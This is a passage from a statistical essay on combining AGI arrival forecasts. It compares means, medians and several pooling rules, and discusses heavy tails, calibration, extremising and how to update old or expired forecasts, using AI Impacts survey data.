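This is a power law, proportional to t^−a. The smaller the exponent a, the heavier the tail, meaning that very long waits are more likely. The mean of a waiting time is the area under the curve of P(T > t), which here is

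E[T] = t₀ + ∫ (t₀ / t)^a dt, with t running from t₀ to infinity

If a is greater than 1, the integral equals t₀ ÷ (a − 1) and the mean is finite. If a is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit and the mean is infinite.

With a = 1 and t₀ = 5, half of all waits are longer than 10 years, a quarter are longer than 20 and an eighth are longer than 40. Waits between 10 and 20 years add 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5 years, to the mean. Waits between 20 and 40 years are half as common but twice as long, so they add the same amount, and so does every later doubling. The doublings never end, so the mean is infinite, even though the median is 10 years.

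With such a tail, a survey's average is always finite but keeps rising as the survey grows. Having ten times as many respondents adds about 11.5 years to the typical average when a = 1 and t₀ = 5, and multiplies it by about ten when a = ½. The midpoint of the range is even less stable, because it depends on the latest answer. When a = 1, the latest of seven answers has an even chance of exceeding 53 years, and the latest of seventy has an even chance of exceeding about 507.

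When the exponent a is between 1 and 2, the distribution has a finite mean but infinite variance, so the average of the responses settles slowly. With a = 1.5, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many respondents, compared with 100 times for a distribution with finite variance.

Putting an upper limit on the answers makes the mean finite, but its value depends on the limit. In the example with a = 1, suppose the form records every wait longer than L years as L years. The mean is then 5 × (1 + ln(L ÷ 5)) years. This is about 20 years for a limit of 100 years, 37 for a limit of 3,000 and 89 for a limit of 100 million.

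The tails of the raw AI Impacts answers appear to be roughly this heavy. Half the answers lie above the median and about 15% above the 85th percentile, so a power law through those two points has an exponent of ln(50 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(85th percentile ÷ median). For the wait until a 50% chance, the exponent is about 1.3 for HLMI and 1.1 for FAOL. For the wait until a 90% chance of FAOL, where the median is 100 years and the 85th percentile is 500, it is about 0.75. Two rounded points can't establish the shape of a tail, but they give little reason to expect a stable mean.

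A heavy tail doesn't require eccentric respondents. One careful forecaster can produce it by being unsure of the hazard rate, the chance per year that AGI arrives given that it hasn't arrived yet. If the forecaster knew that the hazard rate was a constant λ, the probability of still waiting after t years would be e^(−λt), and the mean wait would be 1 ÷ λ. Suppose instead that the forecaster describes their uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that must be positive. It has a shape k and a rate b, and its average is k ÷ b. Averaging over all possible values of λ gives

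P(T > t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × [b^k λ^(k−1) e^(−bλ) ÷ Γ(k)] dλ = (b ÷ (b + t))^k

The expression in square brackets is the gamma density, and λ runs from zero to infinity. Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. When t is much larger than b, the result is close to (b ÷ t)^k, a power law with exponent k. The mean wait is b ÷ (k − 1) if k is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

If k = 1 and b = 10, the average hazard rate is 10% a year. The mean wait is infinite, even though the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 90. Someone certain that the hazard rate was 10% would have a median of about 7 years and a mean of 10. The uncertain forecaster allows for hazard rates very close to zero, and the waits in those cases are long enough to make the mean infinite despite their low probability. With k = 2 and b = 20, the average hazard rate is still 10%,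 but the forecaster gives much less probability to rates near zero, so the mean is 20 years and the median about 8.

AI Impacts also uses gamma distributions, but it fits them to the waiting time itself, so every fitted curve has a thinner tail and a finite mean. The calculation above assumes that the hazard rate is constant over time. If the rate is certain to rise as AI systems improve, very long waits become less likely and the tail may be thin enough for a finite mean. The calculation therefore shows that moderate-looking beliefs can imply an infinite mean, not that every AGI forecast must have one.

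### What the alternatives discard

The main alternatives to the ordinary mean are the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric mean of waiting times. A trimmed mean drops the same number of forecasts from each end and averages the rest. For the seven forecasters, dropping the shortest and longest waits leaves 3, 5, 9, 16 and 34 years, which average 13.4 years and give a date of about 2039.4.

A geometric mean multiplies the n waits together and takes the nth root. Here that is

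(1 × 3 × 5 × 9 × 16 × 34 × 74)^(1/7) = 5,434,560^(1/7) ≈ 9.2 years

which gives a date of about 2035. The table shows how each summary responds to changes in the set. The trimmed mean always drops one forecast from each end.

| Set | Midpoint | Mean | Trimmed mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original seven | 2063.5 | 2046.3 | 2039.4 | 2035.2 | 2035 |
| 2100 becomes 2200 | 2113.5 | 2060.6 | 2039.4 | 2036.4 | 2035 |
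| 2027 becomes 2026 | 2063 | 2046.1 | 2039.4 | 2026 | 2035 |
| An eighth answer, "never" | None | None | 2049.5 | None | 2035 to 2042 |

The median is the steadiest of them, but it doesn't depend on how late the late forecasts are. The three people who expect AGI after 2035 could all name 2036, or all name 3036, and the median would be the same. It can also jump when opinion is polarised. If four people name 2028 and three name 2090, the median is 2028, but if one person switches from 2028 to 2090, it moves by 62 years. Opinion on FAOL is similarly polarised. Adamczewski found that many respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2080 near zero, while many others put it near 100%.

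A trimmed mean keeps some information about distance, but its value depends on how much the analyst trims. Dropping two forecasts from each end gives 2036 instead of 2039.4. A trimmed mean can be calculated when some answers are "never" only if the trimming removes all of them. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, a trimmed mean for the 90% date would require cutting more than 16.5% of the answers from each end. Trimming has to remove answers from both ends, so an analyst who removes only the late answers as outliers is just excluding the sceptics.

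Trimmed means are useful for measuring change between surveys. Grace and colleagues used them in a statistical test comparing the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who named years. The trimmed mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. For FAOL it fell by 37.5 years, with an interval from 13.1 to 62.0. Changes in the ordinary means would mostly have reflected the number of people who typed "never".

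The geometric mean handles very large waits well, because multiplying one wait by ten has the same effect whether the wait is 10 years or 10 million. It is finite even for the power laws above, where it equals t₀ × e^(1/a). However, it is sensitive to very short waits. If the earliest forecaster expects AGI in one month instead of one year, the date falls from 2035.2 to about 2032.4, a larger change than moving another forecaster from 2100 to 2200 would cause. A wait of zero makes the product zero, so a single forecaster who says "this year" fixes the result at 2026.

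The geometric mean also depends on the starting year, unlike an ordinary mean of dates. Counting the same seven dates from 2020 instead of 2026 gives about 2038.5. Counting from 1956 gives about 2043.6, less than three years before the arithmetic mean. The natural starting point is the day each forecast was made, but that day varies in a pool of old and new forecasts. Adamczewski considered the geometric mean for the AI Impacts answers and rejected it for numerical and conceptual reasons. The median was the only way of averaging years that he could apply.

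The median is the best default for a set of single dates, provided the analyst includes "never" answers and reports how many there were. A trimmed mean is a reasonable second figure if the analyst chooses how much to trim before seeing the results. The geometric mean of the years remaining suits forecasts made at the same time, if none is very close to zero.

An ordinary mean is sound when everyone gives a finite date and no single answer has much influence. Seven engineers estimating when a data centre will open might name dates between 18 and 30 months away, and their mean and median would hardly differ. A mean can also be the right figure when a cost rises in proportion to the wait, but then the latest dates must be credible, not typing errors or codes for "never". Recalculating the mean without the latest answer shows how much that answer affects it. In the AGI set, this moves the mean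 from 2046 to 2037, so the mean depends heavily on one person.

Means are also much safer for probabilities than for dates, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who named probabilities gave HLMI within 20 years a mean chance of 34.7% and a median of 30%. Among those who named years, the mean wait for a 50% chance was more than 65 times the median. For FAOL within 20 years, the mean probability was 12.3% and the median 2%. That gap reflects a real difference of opinion between a sceptical majority and a minority who thought FAOL fairly likely, and no single respondent could have produced it.

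## How can whole probability distributions be combined?

Averaging probabilities instead of dates limits the effect of very late answers, but analysts disagree about how to combine whole distributions. The choice of method can move the pooled 50% date by more than a decade and the 90% date by much more.

### Four pooling rules

Suppose n forecasters each supply a cumulative distribution Fᵢ(t), which reaches probability p in year Qᵢ(p). An analyst can combine the curves vertically, by fixing a year and combining the probabilities, or horizontally, by fixing a probability and combining the years.

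The linear pool is the vertical average, and AI Impacts uses it for its published dates:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The geometric mean of odds is also vertical, but it works on odds. A probability of 20% has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 4. The analyst multiplies everyone's odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

Oᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t) ÷ (1 − Fᵢ(t))

O(t) = [O₁(t) × … × Oₙ(t)]^(1/n)

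F(t) = O(t) ÷ (1 + O(t))

Quantile averaging is the horizontal average:

Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] ÷ n

The median curve takes the middle probability at each year:

F(t) = median of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t)

Adamczewski notes that the median gives the same curve whether it is taken vertically, across probabilities at each year, or horizontally, across dates at each probability. He suspects that this is a theorem and asks readers for a proof. A short proof works for an odd number of forecasters with continuous, rising curves. The median probability at year t is at least p exactly when more than half the forecasters give at least p by then. Those forecasters' dates for p are t or earlier, so the median date for p is also t or earlier. With an even number, the two curves can differ if the median is defined as the halfway point between the middle two values. For two forecasters, the vertical median is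 the linear pool and the horizontal median is the quantile average.

### Two forecasters, one fast and one slow

Suppose one forecaster's median wait for AGI is 5 years and another's is 50. Both assume a constant hazard rate, so the fast forecaster's probability that AGI is still to come halves every 5 years, and the slow forecaster's halves every 50:

F_fast(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/5)

F_slow(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/50)

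| | Fast | Slow | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by year 5 | 50% | 7% | 28% | 21% | 12% |
| Chance by year 13 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| Chance by year 50 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% | 97% | 72% |
| Wait for a 90% chance | 17 years | 166 years | 116 years | 35 years | 91 years |
| Mean wait | 7.2 years | 72.1 years | 39.7 years | 16.5 years | 39.7 years |

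The linear pool reaches 50% at about year 13, when the two forecasters' probabilities add up to 100%. The fast forecaster is nearly certain long before the slow one's probability has risen much, so the pool's median is far closer to year 5 than to year 50.

Quantile averaging gives a median of 27.5 years, the average of 5 and 50. The averaged curve also has a constant hazard rate, because the date for a given probability is the same multiple of the median for both forecasters. Its mean wait equals the linear pool's, since both rules average the forecasters' means. The linear pool is more spread out, with a standard deviation of 61 years against 40, because it keeps the fast forecaster's early dates and the slow forecaster's late ones, while quantile averaging replaces each pair of dates with one in between.

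The geometric mean of odds also gives 50% at year 13. When two probabilities add up to 100%, their odds are reciprocals, so the geometric mean of the odds is 1, which is a probability of 50%. This works for any two forecasters with equal weights, but not for larger groups. If a third forecaster with a median of 20 years joins, the pooled median is about 15.7 years for the linear pool, 14.7 for the geometric mean of odds, 25 for the quantile average and 20 for the median curve, which is the same as the new forecaster's own curve.

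Both before and after year 13, the geometric mean of odds is closer to the forecaster whose probability is closer to 0% or 100%. At year 5, the odds are 1 to 1 and about 1 to 14, which combine to 1 to 3.7, or 21%. At year 50, they are 1,023 to 1 and 1 to 1, which combine to 32 to 1, or 97%. Raising one forecast from 99% to 99.9% barely changes a linear pool, but it multiplies that forecast's odds by about ten.

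The 99.9% is somewhat suspect because it comes from the assumed shape of the curve. Someone who expects AGI in about 5 years may never have thought about year 50. If the fast forecaster had allowed a 5% chance of "never" and given 95% by year 50, the linear pool would have fallen from 75% to 72.5%, and the geometric mean of odds from 97% to 81%.

The geometric mean of odds gives a 76% chance that AGI arrives between years 5 and 50, which is higher than either forecaster's own probability for that period (50% for the fast forecaster and 43% for the slow one). The linear pool gives 47%.

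### What the rules do to survey answers

AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves with a linear pool. Adamczewski compares that method's results for the 2023 survey with those of his own method, which takes the median of the merged HLMI and FAOL answers. His rerun of the original method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The third row below is a rough estimate of what the linear pool would have given if AI Impacts had merged the two groups with equal weight. The estimate uses linear interpolation between the known points.

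| Answers and rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, linear pool (estimate) | about 2037 | about 2080 | after 2110 |
| Merged, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the answers accounts for the whole move from 2047 to 2073. Under the old rule, merging alone would have pushed the 50% date to about 2080, and using the median curve then made it slightly earlier. Adamczewski also reports that his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates when applied to HLMI and FAOL separately.

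The pooling rule mainly affects the early and late ends of the combined distribution. Switching from the linear pool to the median moved the 20% date about 11 years later, to 2048, and brought the 80% date forward from some time after 2110 to 2103. This narrowed the range between them, even though the two groups being combined disagreed. A reader who sees only 2048 and 2103 might think the researchers had become more certain. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and says he chose it only because it works the same way in both directions.

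In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a 2019 survey that asked 296 machine learning researchers when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They fitted gamma curves and took the median of each of the two parameters, which gave a 50% date of 2060. Averaging the probabilities instead gave nearly the same 50% date but a flatter curve. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the gamma curve, which always climbs towards 100% and so can't represent a respondent who thinks the milestone may never happen.

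The horizontal average does worse on surveys because it is an average of dates and has the weaknesses described in the previous section. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when a single broadly capable system could do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The average waits for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 58, 106 and 219 years, while the median curve reached those probabilities in 28, 56 and 99 years. The averages were about twice as long even though the researchers had excluded answers above 5,000 years, which they treated as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave such an answer to this question.

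### Zeros, certainties and the choice of curve

Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean of odds to the AI Impacts data because some respondents gave probabilities of 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other respondents think. An answer of 100% has infinite odds. If the group includes both, the calculation involves multiplying zero by infinity, which is undefined. Such answers are common. The median probability for full automation of labour (FAOL) within 10 years was 0%.

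Computer rounding adds another distortion. Computers can store 10^(−18), but they round 1 − 10^(−18) to exactly 1. A fitted curve extremely close to 100% therefore becomes a certainty, while one equally close to 0% does not.

One fix is to winsorise the answers, which means raising any probability below a chosen floor to that floor and lowering any above a chosen ceiling to that ceiling. But the result depends on the floor. Suppose half of a group says 10% and the other half says 0%. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 3.2% with a floor of 1%, 1.0% with a floor of 0.1%, and 0.3% with a floor of 0.01%. The linear pool gives 5% with no floor. On the AI Impacts data, Adamczewski found that the linear pool roughly matched a geometric mean of odds with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%. He considers those limits extreme, since respondents were asked for their 10% and 90%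 dates.

The type of curve mattered much less, although some individual fits were bad. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the pooled curve hardly changed.

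He says he doesn't fully understand why, but the arithmetic of the linear pool explains much of it. An error of ten percentage points in one curve out of 1,714 changes the pooled probability by less than a hundredth of a point. If 15% of the curves had such an error, all in the same direction, the pooled probability would change by only 1.5 points. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to errors. If 15% of the curves overstated the odds as badly as in the example above, a pooled probability of 50% would become 73%.

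### When there is no middle

Opinions on FAOL form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, for both 2080 and 2100. Adamczewski found no such split in the HLMI answers, although they were also lopsided.

Suppose 60 people out of 100 give FAOL a 2% chance by some year and 40 give it 98%. The linear pool is 40%, the geometric mean of odds is 31% and the median is 2%. If 11 people switch from 2% to 98%, the first two rise to 51% and 52%, and the median jumps to 98%. Nobody in the group holds the view that either average describes. The median matches the larger cluster's view, but it can flip when a few people change their answers.

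The clusters also explain the FAOL date of 2843. By 2500, most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but enough are still low to keep the average below 80% for centuries more, though how low they are does not affect the median.

No pooling rule can fix this, so the analyst should also show the spread of opinion. Adamczewski does this for the merged answers by shading the middle half of the curves. A quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The pooled figure is 20%. Some of that spread comes from the wording effects described earlier.

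### Properties that a rule should have

Statisticians have tried to choose a pooling rule by listing properties that any sensible rule should have. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys this work. Two of the properties it covers are directly relevant to AGI dates.

One criterion for a pooling method is that the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probability each forecaster gives that event. The linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average of the forecasters' probabilities, meets this criterion. An analyst can find the pooled chance of AGI between years 5 and 50 by pooling the forecasters' chances for that period, or by subtracting the pooled chance by year 5 from the pooled chance by year 50. The linear pool gives the same answer both ways, but the geometric mean of odds gives 47% by the first method and 76% by the second. When there are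 three or more possible outcomes, only weighted arithmetic averages meet the criterion.

The other property is being externally Bayesian, which means that updating each forecaster's probability on new evidence and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating. Suppose two forecasters give AGI by 2035 chances of 10% and 50%, and then a result appears that is twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. Doubling the odds raises their probabilities to 18% and 67%, and the linear pool of these is 42%. Linear pooling first gives 30%, which the same evidence raises to 46%. The geometric mean of odds gives 40% either way, because doubling every forecaster's odds doubles their geometric mean.

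The geometric mean of odds has this advantage only for a single yes-or-no question, though advocates sometimes treat it as general. The advantage is lost when an analyst applies the rule to a whole curve, one year at a time. If 5 years pass without AGI, the fast and slow forecasters have the same outlooks as at the start, because their hazard rates are constant. Pooling those outlooks afresh gives a 50% chance of AGI in the next 13 years, but updating the original pooled curve gives 54%.

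Keeping the property for whole distributions requires a different rule. It takes the geometric mean of the probability densities, roughly the chances that forecasters give to each year, and rescales the result to add to 100%. For the fast and slow forecasters, it gives a constant hazard rate with a median of only 9.1 years. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, observes that this kind of averaging concentrates probability where the experts agree.

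The linear pool fails this test by a wider margin. Updating it after 5 years without AGI gives a 40% chance of AGI in the next 13 years, against 50% for a fresh pool. That may be reasonable if the fast and slow forecasters hold rival theories and only one can be right. In that case, 5 years without AGI should count against the fast forecaster, and updating the pool reduces that forecaster's weight.

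A rule for combining distributions can't have every attractive property. The statistician Christian Genest showed that two intuitively appealing axioms of group rationality together lead to a rule that adopts one person's opinion and ignores everybody else's.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Another way to choose a rule is by whether it produces calibrated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that an average of calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated if the forecasts differ and each has some weight.

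Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters each see an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. If both clues point to the event, both forecasters say 80%, and so does their average. But each clue multiplies the odds by 4, so together they raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The average is too close to 50% because it doesn't combine the two forecasters' evidence.

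Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to whole distributions. If the individual distributions have the right amount of spread, a linear pool of them has too much. They also point out that linear pools still work well in practice because individual forecasts are often too narrow, and the extra spread corrects for this.

Their preferred remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool, which averages the probabilities and then passes the result through an adjustable curve:

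F(t) = B[w₁F₁(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)]

Here the weights w add up to 1, and B is the cumulative distribution of a beta variable, whose two parameters can widen or narrow the pooled forecast. Setting both to 1 gives the ordinary linear pool. Gneiting and Ranjan tried the method on daily share-price returns and on maximum temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies it to waiting times, which are mathematically the same kind of quantity as AGI dates. In each case the parameters come from past forecasts whose outcomes are known, and there are none of these for AGI.

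Quantile averaging gives a narrower forecast without any fitting. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that it has the same mean as the linear pool and always has a lower variance, as in the example of the fast and slow forecasters. They favour it based on evidence from professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation.

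Cooke objects that the narrowness of a quantile average has nothing to do with how much the experts know. Its variance doesn't depend on how far apart their forecasts are. If one expert is nearly sure of a date within 5 years of 2030, and another of a date within 5 years of 2090, quantile averaging puts nearly all the probability within 5 years of 2060, which both experts think is almost impossible. The linear pool keeps the probability around 2030 and 2090.

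Cooke compared the rules on 49 studies in which 530 experts had given ranges for quantities that the researchers already knew. A statistical test checked whether the true values fell inside the ranges as often as they should have. At the 5% level, the quantile average failed in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool failed in 2. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed individually, so the linear pool's extra spread made up for widespread overconfidence, which is consistent with Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem.

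The two sets of evidence are compatible. Economists forecasting next year's inflation usually differ by a percentage point or so, and adding that disagreement to their individual uncertainty may make the pool too wide. The experts in Cooke's studies were often far apart and overconfident. AGI forecasters look more like Cooke's experts, since many give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% and their dates differ by decades. In the discussion of *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about Adamczewski's report, one commenter doubted that people who answered 100% really meant something like 90%, and concluded they were overconfident.

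### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, the best-known advocate of the geometric mean of odds among AI forecasters, recommends it as the default for yes-or-no questions. Adamczewski illustrates the main argument for it with two forecasters who give probabilities of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the lower forecast changes to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the average is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Someone who says 0.1% instead of 1% may have strong evidence, and averaging the probabilities (the linear pool) discards most of it.

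*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, takes the same figures of 1% and 10% and calls 3.2% a bad answer. It imagines somebody who knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which of two experts to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be the right one to believe, the laws of probability give

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

The dispute is over why the forecasters disagree. If each has seen different evidence and weighed it well, an extreme probability is informative and shouldn't be lost in an average. But if they have rival models of the world and one is wrong, the average is correct, because a wrong model that gives extreme probabilities should have no more than its share of influence. Sevilla himself accepted something like this when asked about estimates of extinction risk that differed by many orders of magnitude because each came from fitting a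 different curve to the same data. He preferred the arithmetic mean.

Disagreement about AGI looks mostly like the second case. Forecasters have largely seen the same benchmark results and trends in computing power, but they disagree about whether those trends will continue and what they will lead to. Employees of AI companies who have used unreleased systems are an exception, and their confidence may reflect some private information.

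In 2022, the forecasting team Samotsvety pooled forecasts from 11 members using the geometric mean of odds, after dropping the highest and lowest answers to each question. This gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, from answers between 10% and 70%, and a 73% chance by 2100. For transformative AI by 2100, the answers ranged from 45% to 99.5%, and the trimmed result was 81%. Including the two extreme answers would have raised it to about 84%. Trimming one answer from each end also removes a lone 0% or 100%, but it would not have been enough for the AI Impacts data, which contain many such answers.

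### Should the pooled forecast be more extreme?

The example of the two clues suggests going further than the geometric mean of odds. When both forecasters said 80%, every rule so far would have returned 80%, but the right answer was 94%. Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 50% to make up for this. A common version raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

O_new = O^a

In the clue example, a = 2 correctly turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, a would be 1, meaning no adjustment. The correct power therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. The statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues estimated this power from forecasts of geopolitical events, and their extremised pool beat several simpler averages. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) also argues for extremising.

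Extremising a whole AGI curve lowers the early probabilities and raises the late ones. For the fast and slow forecasters, a power of 1.5 reduces the chance of AGI by year 5 from 21% to 12% and raises the chance by year 50 from 97% to above 99%. The 50% date stays at year 13. So the adjustment removes much of the probability of early arrival without any new evidence about AI.

Extremising can even move the forecast in the wrong direction. The clue example started from a 50% chance, so pushing away from 50% was correct. Suppose instead that AGI by some early year starts with a 10% chance, and two forecasters each see an independent clue that raises it to 25%. Each clue triples the odds, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3. Together they multiply the odds by nine, to 1 to 1, so the correct probability is 50%. The usual formula with a = 2 takes the pooled 25% and lowers it to 10%, the probability before either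 clue. To extremise correctly, an analyst needs to know the starting probability for every year on the curve, and people who disagree about AGI also disagree about those starting probabilities.

### Does the evidence transfer to AGI?

Most of the evidence for the geometric mean of odds and for extremising comes from yes-or-no questions that resolve within months or a few years. Researchers can score hundreds of these questions in a tournament and see which rule, and which extremising power, would have done best. Forecasters also learn from the results, and habitually overconfident ones lose points and can correct themselves.

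AGI dates lack nearly all of this. A curve can be read as dozens of yes-or-no questions, one for each year, and a single arrival date would settle them all. Even AGI's arrival would therefore provide only one observation for comparing the rules. A power that suits election questions may also be wrong for AGI, because election forecasters may share more or less of their evidence than AGI forecasters do.

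Cooke's studies are closer to AGI forecasting in one respect, because the experts gave ranges for uncertain quantities instead of probabilities for yes-or-no events. They show that a linear pool can still work well when individual experts are quite overconfident. But the researchers already knew those quantities and could check the answers immediately, so the studies can't show how experts perform on a date that may be 50 years away.

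Forecasts of smaller AI milestones would be a better test. The AI Impacts surveys asked when AI would be able to do many narrower things, and some of the predicted dates have passed or soon will. An analyst could apply each pooling rule to the original answers and score the resulting curves against the dates the milestones arrived. The scoring would also have to include milestones that haven't happened yet, because otherwise the sample would lean towards early arrivals.

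Without such a test, the linear pool is probably the best starting point for AGI curves. It can include people who answer 0%, 100% or "never", it gives consistent probabilities for any period, and its excess spread is less dangerous than false precision when the forecasters are overconfident. Its main drawback is that a minority of sceptics can delay late dates, such as the 80% date, by centuries, as they did for FAOL. The median curve is a useful comparison for those dates, provided the reader also sees how many people are in each camp.

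## What should be done with old forecasts?

The pooling rules above treat every forecast as if it were made today, but published lists mix forecasts from many years. As a result, the evidence behind a forecast may be out of date, one source may appear several times, and the predicted date may already have passed. These are separate problems. A forecast of 2045 made in 2016 suffers only from old evidence, while a forecast of 2025 made in 2024 had fairly recent evidence, but its date has passed.

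Repetition is the easiest problem to fix, because a compiler can keep only the latest forecast from each source. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland (2026) lists 15 median AGI dates, or rough equivalents, that his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo gave between 2018 and January 2026. They start at 2070, drop to 2027 by the end of 2022 and finish at December 2030. A compiler who averaged all 15 would count Kokotajlo 15 times and get about 2033, which is later than any median he had given since early 2020.

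There are two exceptions. A forecaster who looks at new evidence and names the same year again has made a new forecast, and the compiler should use the date of the repeated forecast. And if the latest statement gives no probability, an earlier one that gave a probability may be more useful.

### Dates that have passed

Suppose it is the end of 2032, AGI has not arrived, and an analyst still has the seven invented forecasts of 2027, 2029, 2031, 2035, 2042, 2060 and 2100. The three earliest dates have passed.

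Deleting them leaves 2035, 2042, 2060 and 2100, with a mean of about 2059 and a median of 2051. The original median was 2035, so it has moved 16 years later even though none of the remaining forecasters has changed their mind. If nothing happens by the end of 2035, the analyst will delete that date too, and the median will become 2060. Deletion removes only the earliest forecasts, so it biases the set towards late dates, just as dropping answers of "never" biases it towards early ones.

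Keeping the expired dates has the opposite fault, because the median stays at 2035 and the mean at about 2046 even though three of the seven dates are now impossible. If the forecasters had supplied full probability distributions, much of the pooled probability would still fall in years that have passed.

The best remedy is to ask the three forecasters again. If each now named 2037, the median of the seven would be 2037 and the mean about 2050. An analyst who can't ask them can set a limit on the age of forecasts and apply it to everyone, whatever year they named. A limit that removes a 2015 forecast of 2100 would then also remove a 2015 forecast of 2030.

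A forecaster isn't proven wrong when their median date passes without AGI. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2029 also gave a 50% chance that it would arrive later or never, and that half of the forecast is still usable.

### Updating on the absence of AGI

To use it, the analyst conditions the distribution on the event not having happened. If F(t) is the original probability of arrival by year t, and AGI has not arrived by year s, then for any later year

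P(T ≤ t | T > s) = [F(t) − F(s)] ÷ [1 − F(s)]

This removes the probability before s and scales up the rest to make 100%.

The earlier forecaster, whose median was 2033, gave a total of 34% to the years 2027 to 2030. If 2030 ends without AGI, 66% of the original probability remains. Half of that is 33%, so the new median is the year in which the original curve reaches 34% + 33% = 67%, which is 2042. Four years without AGI would move the median nine years later and raise the chance of "after 2053 or never" from 10% to about 15%.

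The same formula applies to the Samotsvety team's January 2026 forecast, which gave a 10% chance of AGI that year and a 50% chance by 2041. If 2026 ends without AGI, the chance by 2041 falls to (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or about 44%.

In a linear pool, conditioning also changes how much each forecaster counts. The fast and slow forecasters of the previous section had median waits of 5 and 50 years, constant hazard rates and equal weights. The fast forecaster gave only a 2^(−13/5) = 0.1649 chance of thirteen years passing without AGI, while the slow one gave 2^(−13/50) = 0.8351. If thirteen years do pass without it, the fast forecaster's weight becomes

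0.5 × 0.1649 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1649 + 0.5 × 0.8351) ≈ 16%

The pooled hazard rate is the weighted average of the two forecasters' rates, 13.86% and 1.386% a year. It starts at 7.6% a year. After thirteen years it is

0.1649 × 13.86% + 0.8351 × 1.386% ≈ 3.4%

The pool's median wait has risen from about 13 years at the start to about 37, because the slow forecaster now has most of the weight.

The calculation uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived, so it would give the same answer whether AI had made no progress in thirteen years or had come to do nine-tenths of human work. The two forecasters would return to equal weight if the progress over those years were about five times as likely if the fast forecaster is right as if the slow one is (0.8351 ÷ 0.1649 ≈ 5.1). Rapid progress could easily be that much more likely if the fast forecaster is right.

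Over short periods, evidence of progress can matter far more than the fact that AGI has not yet arrived. In late 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

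If a rival model had given it 40% and METR's estimate is right, the odds on the rival model should rise more than tenfold. Three months without AGI multiply the odds on the fast forecaster against the slow one by only 0.97. METR's estimate was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The actual update should therefore be smaller, but still larger than the one from three months without AGI.

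Conditioning is therefore best for a forecast whose author can't be reached and whose probability curve is known. If a forecast gives only a date, the analyst has to assume a curve before conditioning, and the result depends on that assumption.

### Four surveys and a half-life

None of the 50% dates from the AI Impacts survey (ESPAI) has passed, so its main problem is that its forecasts rest on old evidence. The table covers the survey's four rounds. The 2024 dates and the HLMI series come from Portfolio, the earlier FAOL dates from Grace and colleagues, and the sample sizes from AI Impacts.

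| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | Wait for HLMI | FAOL, 50% date |
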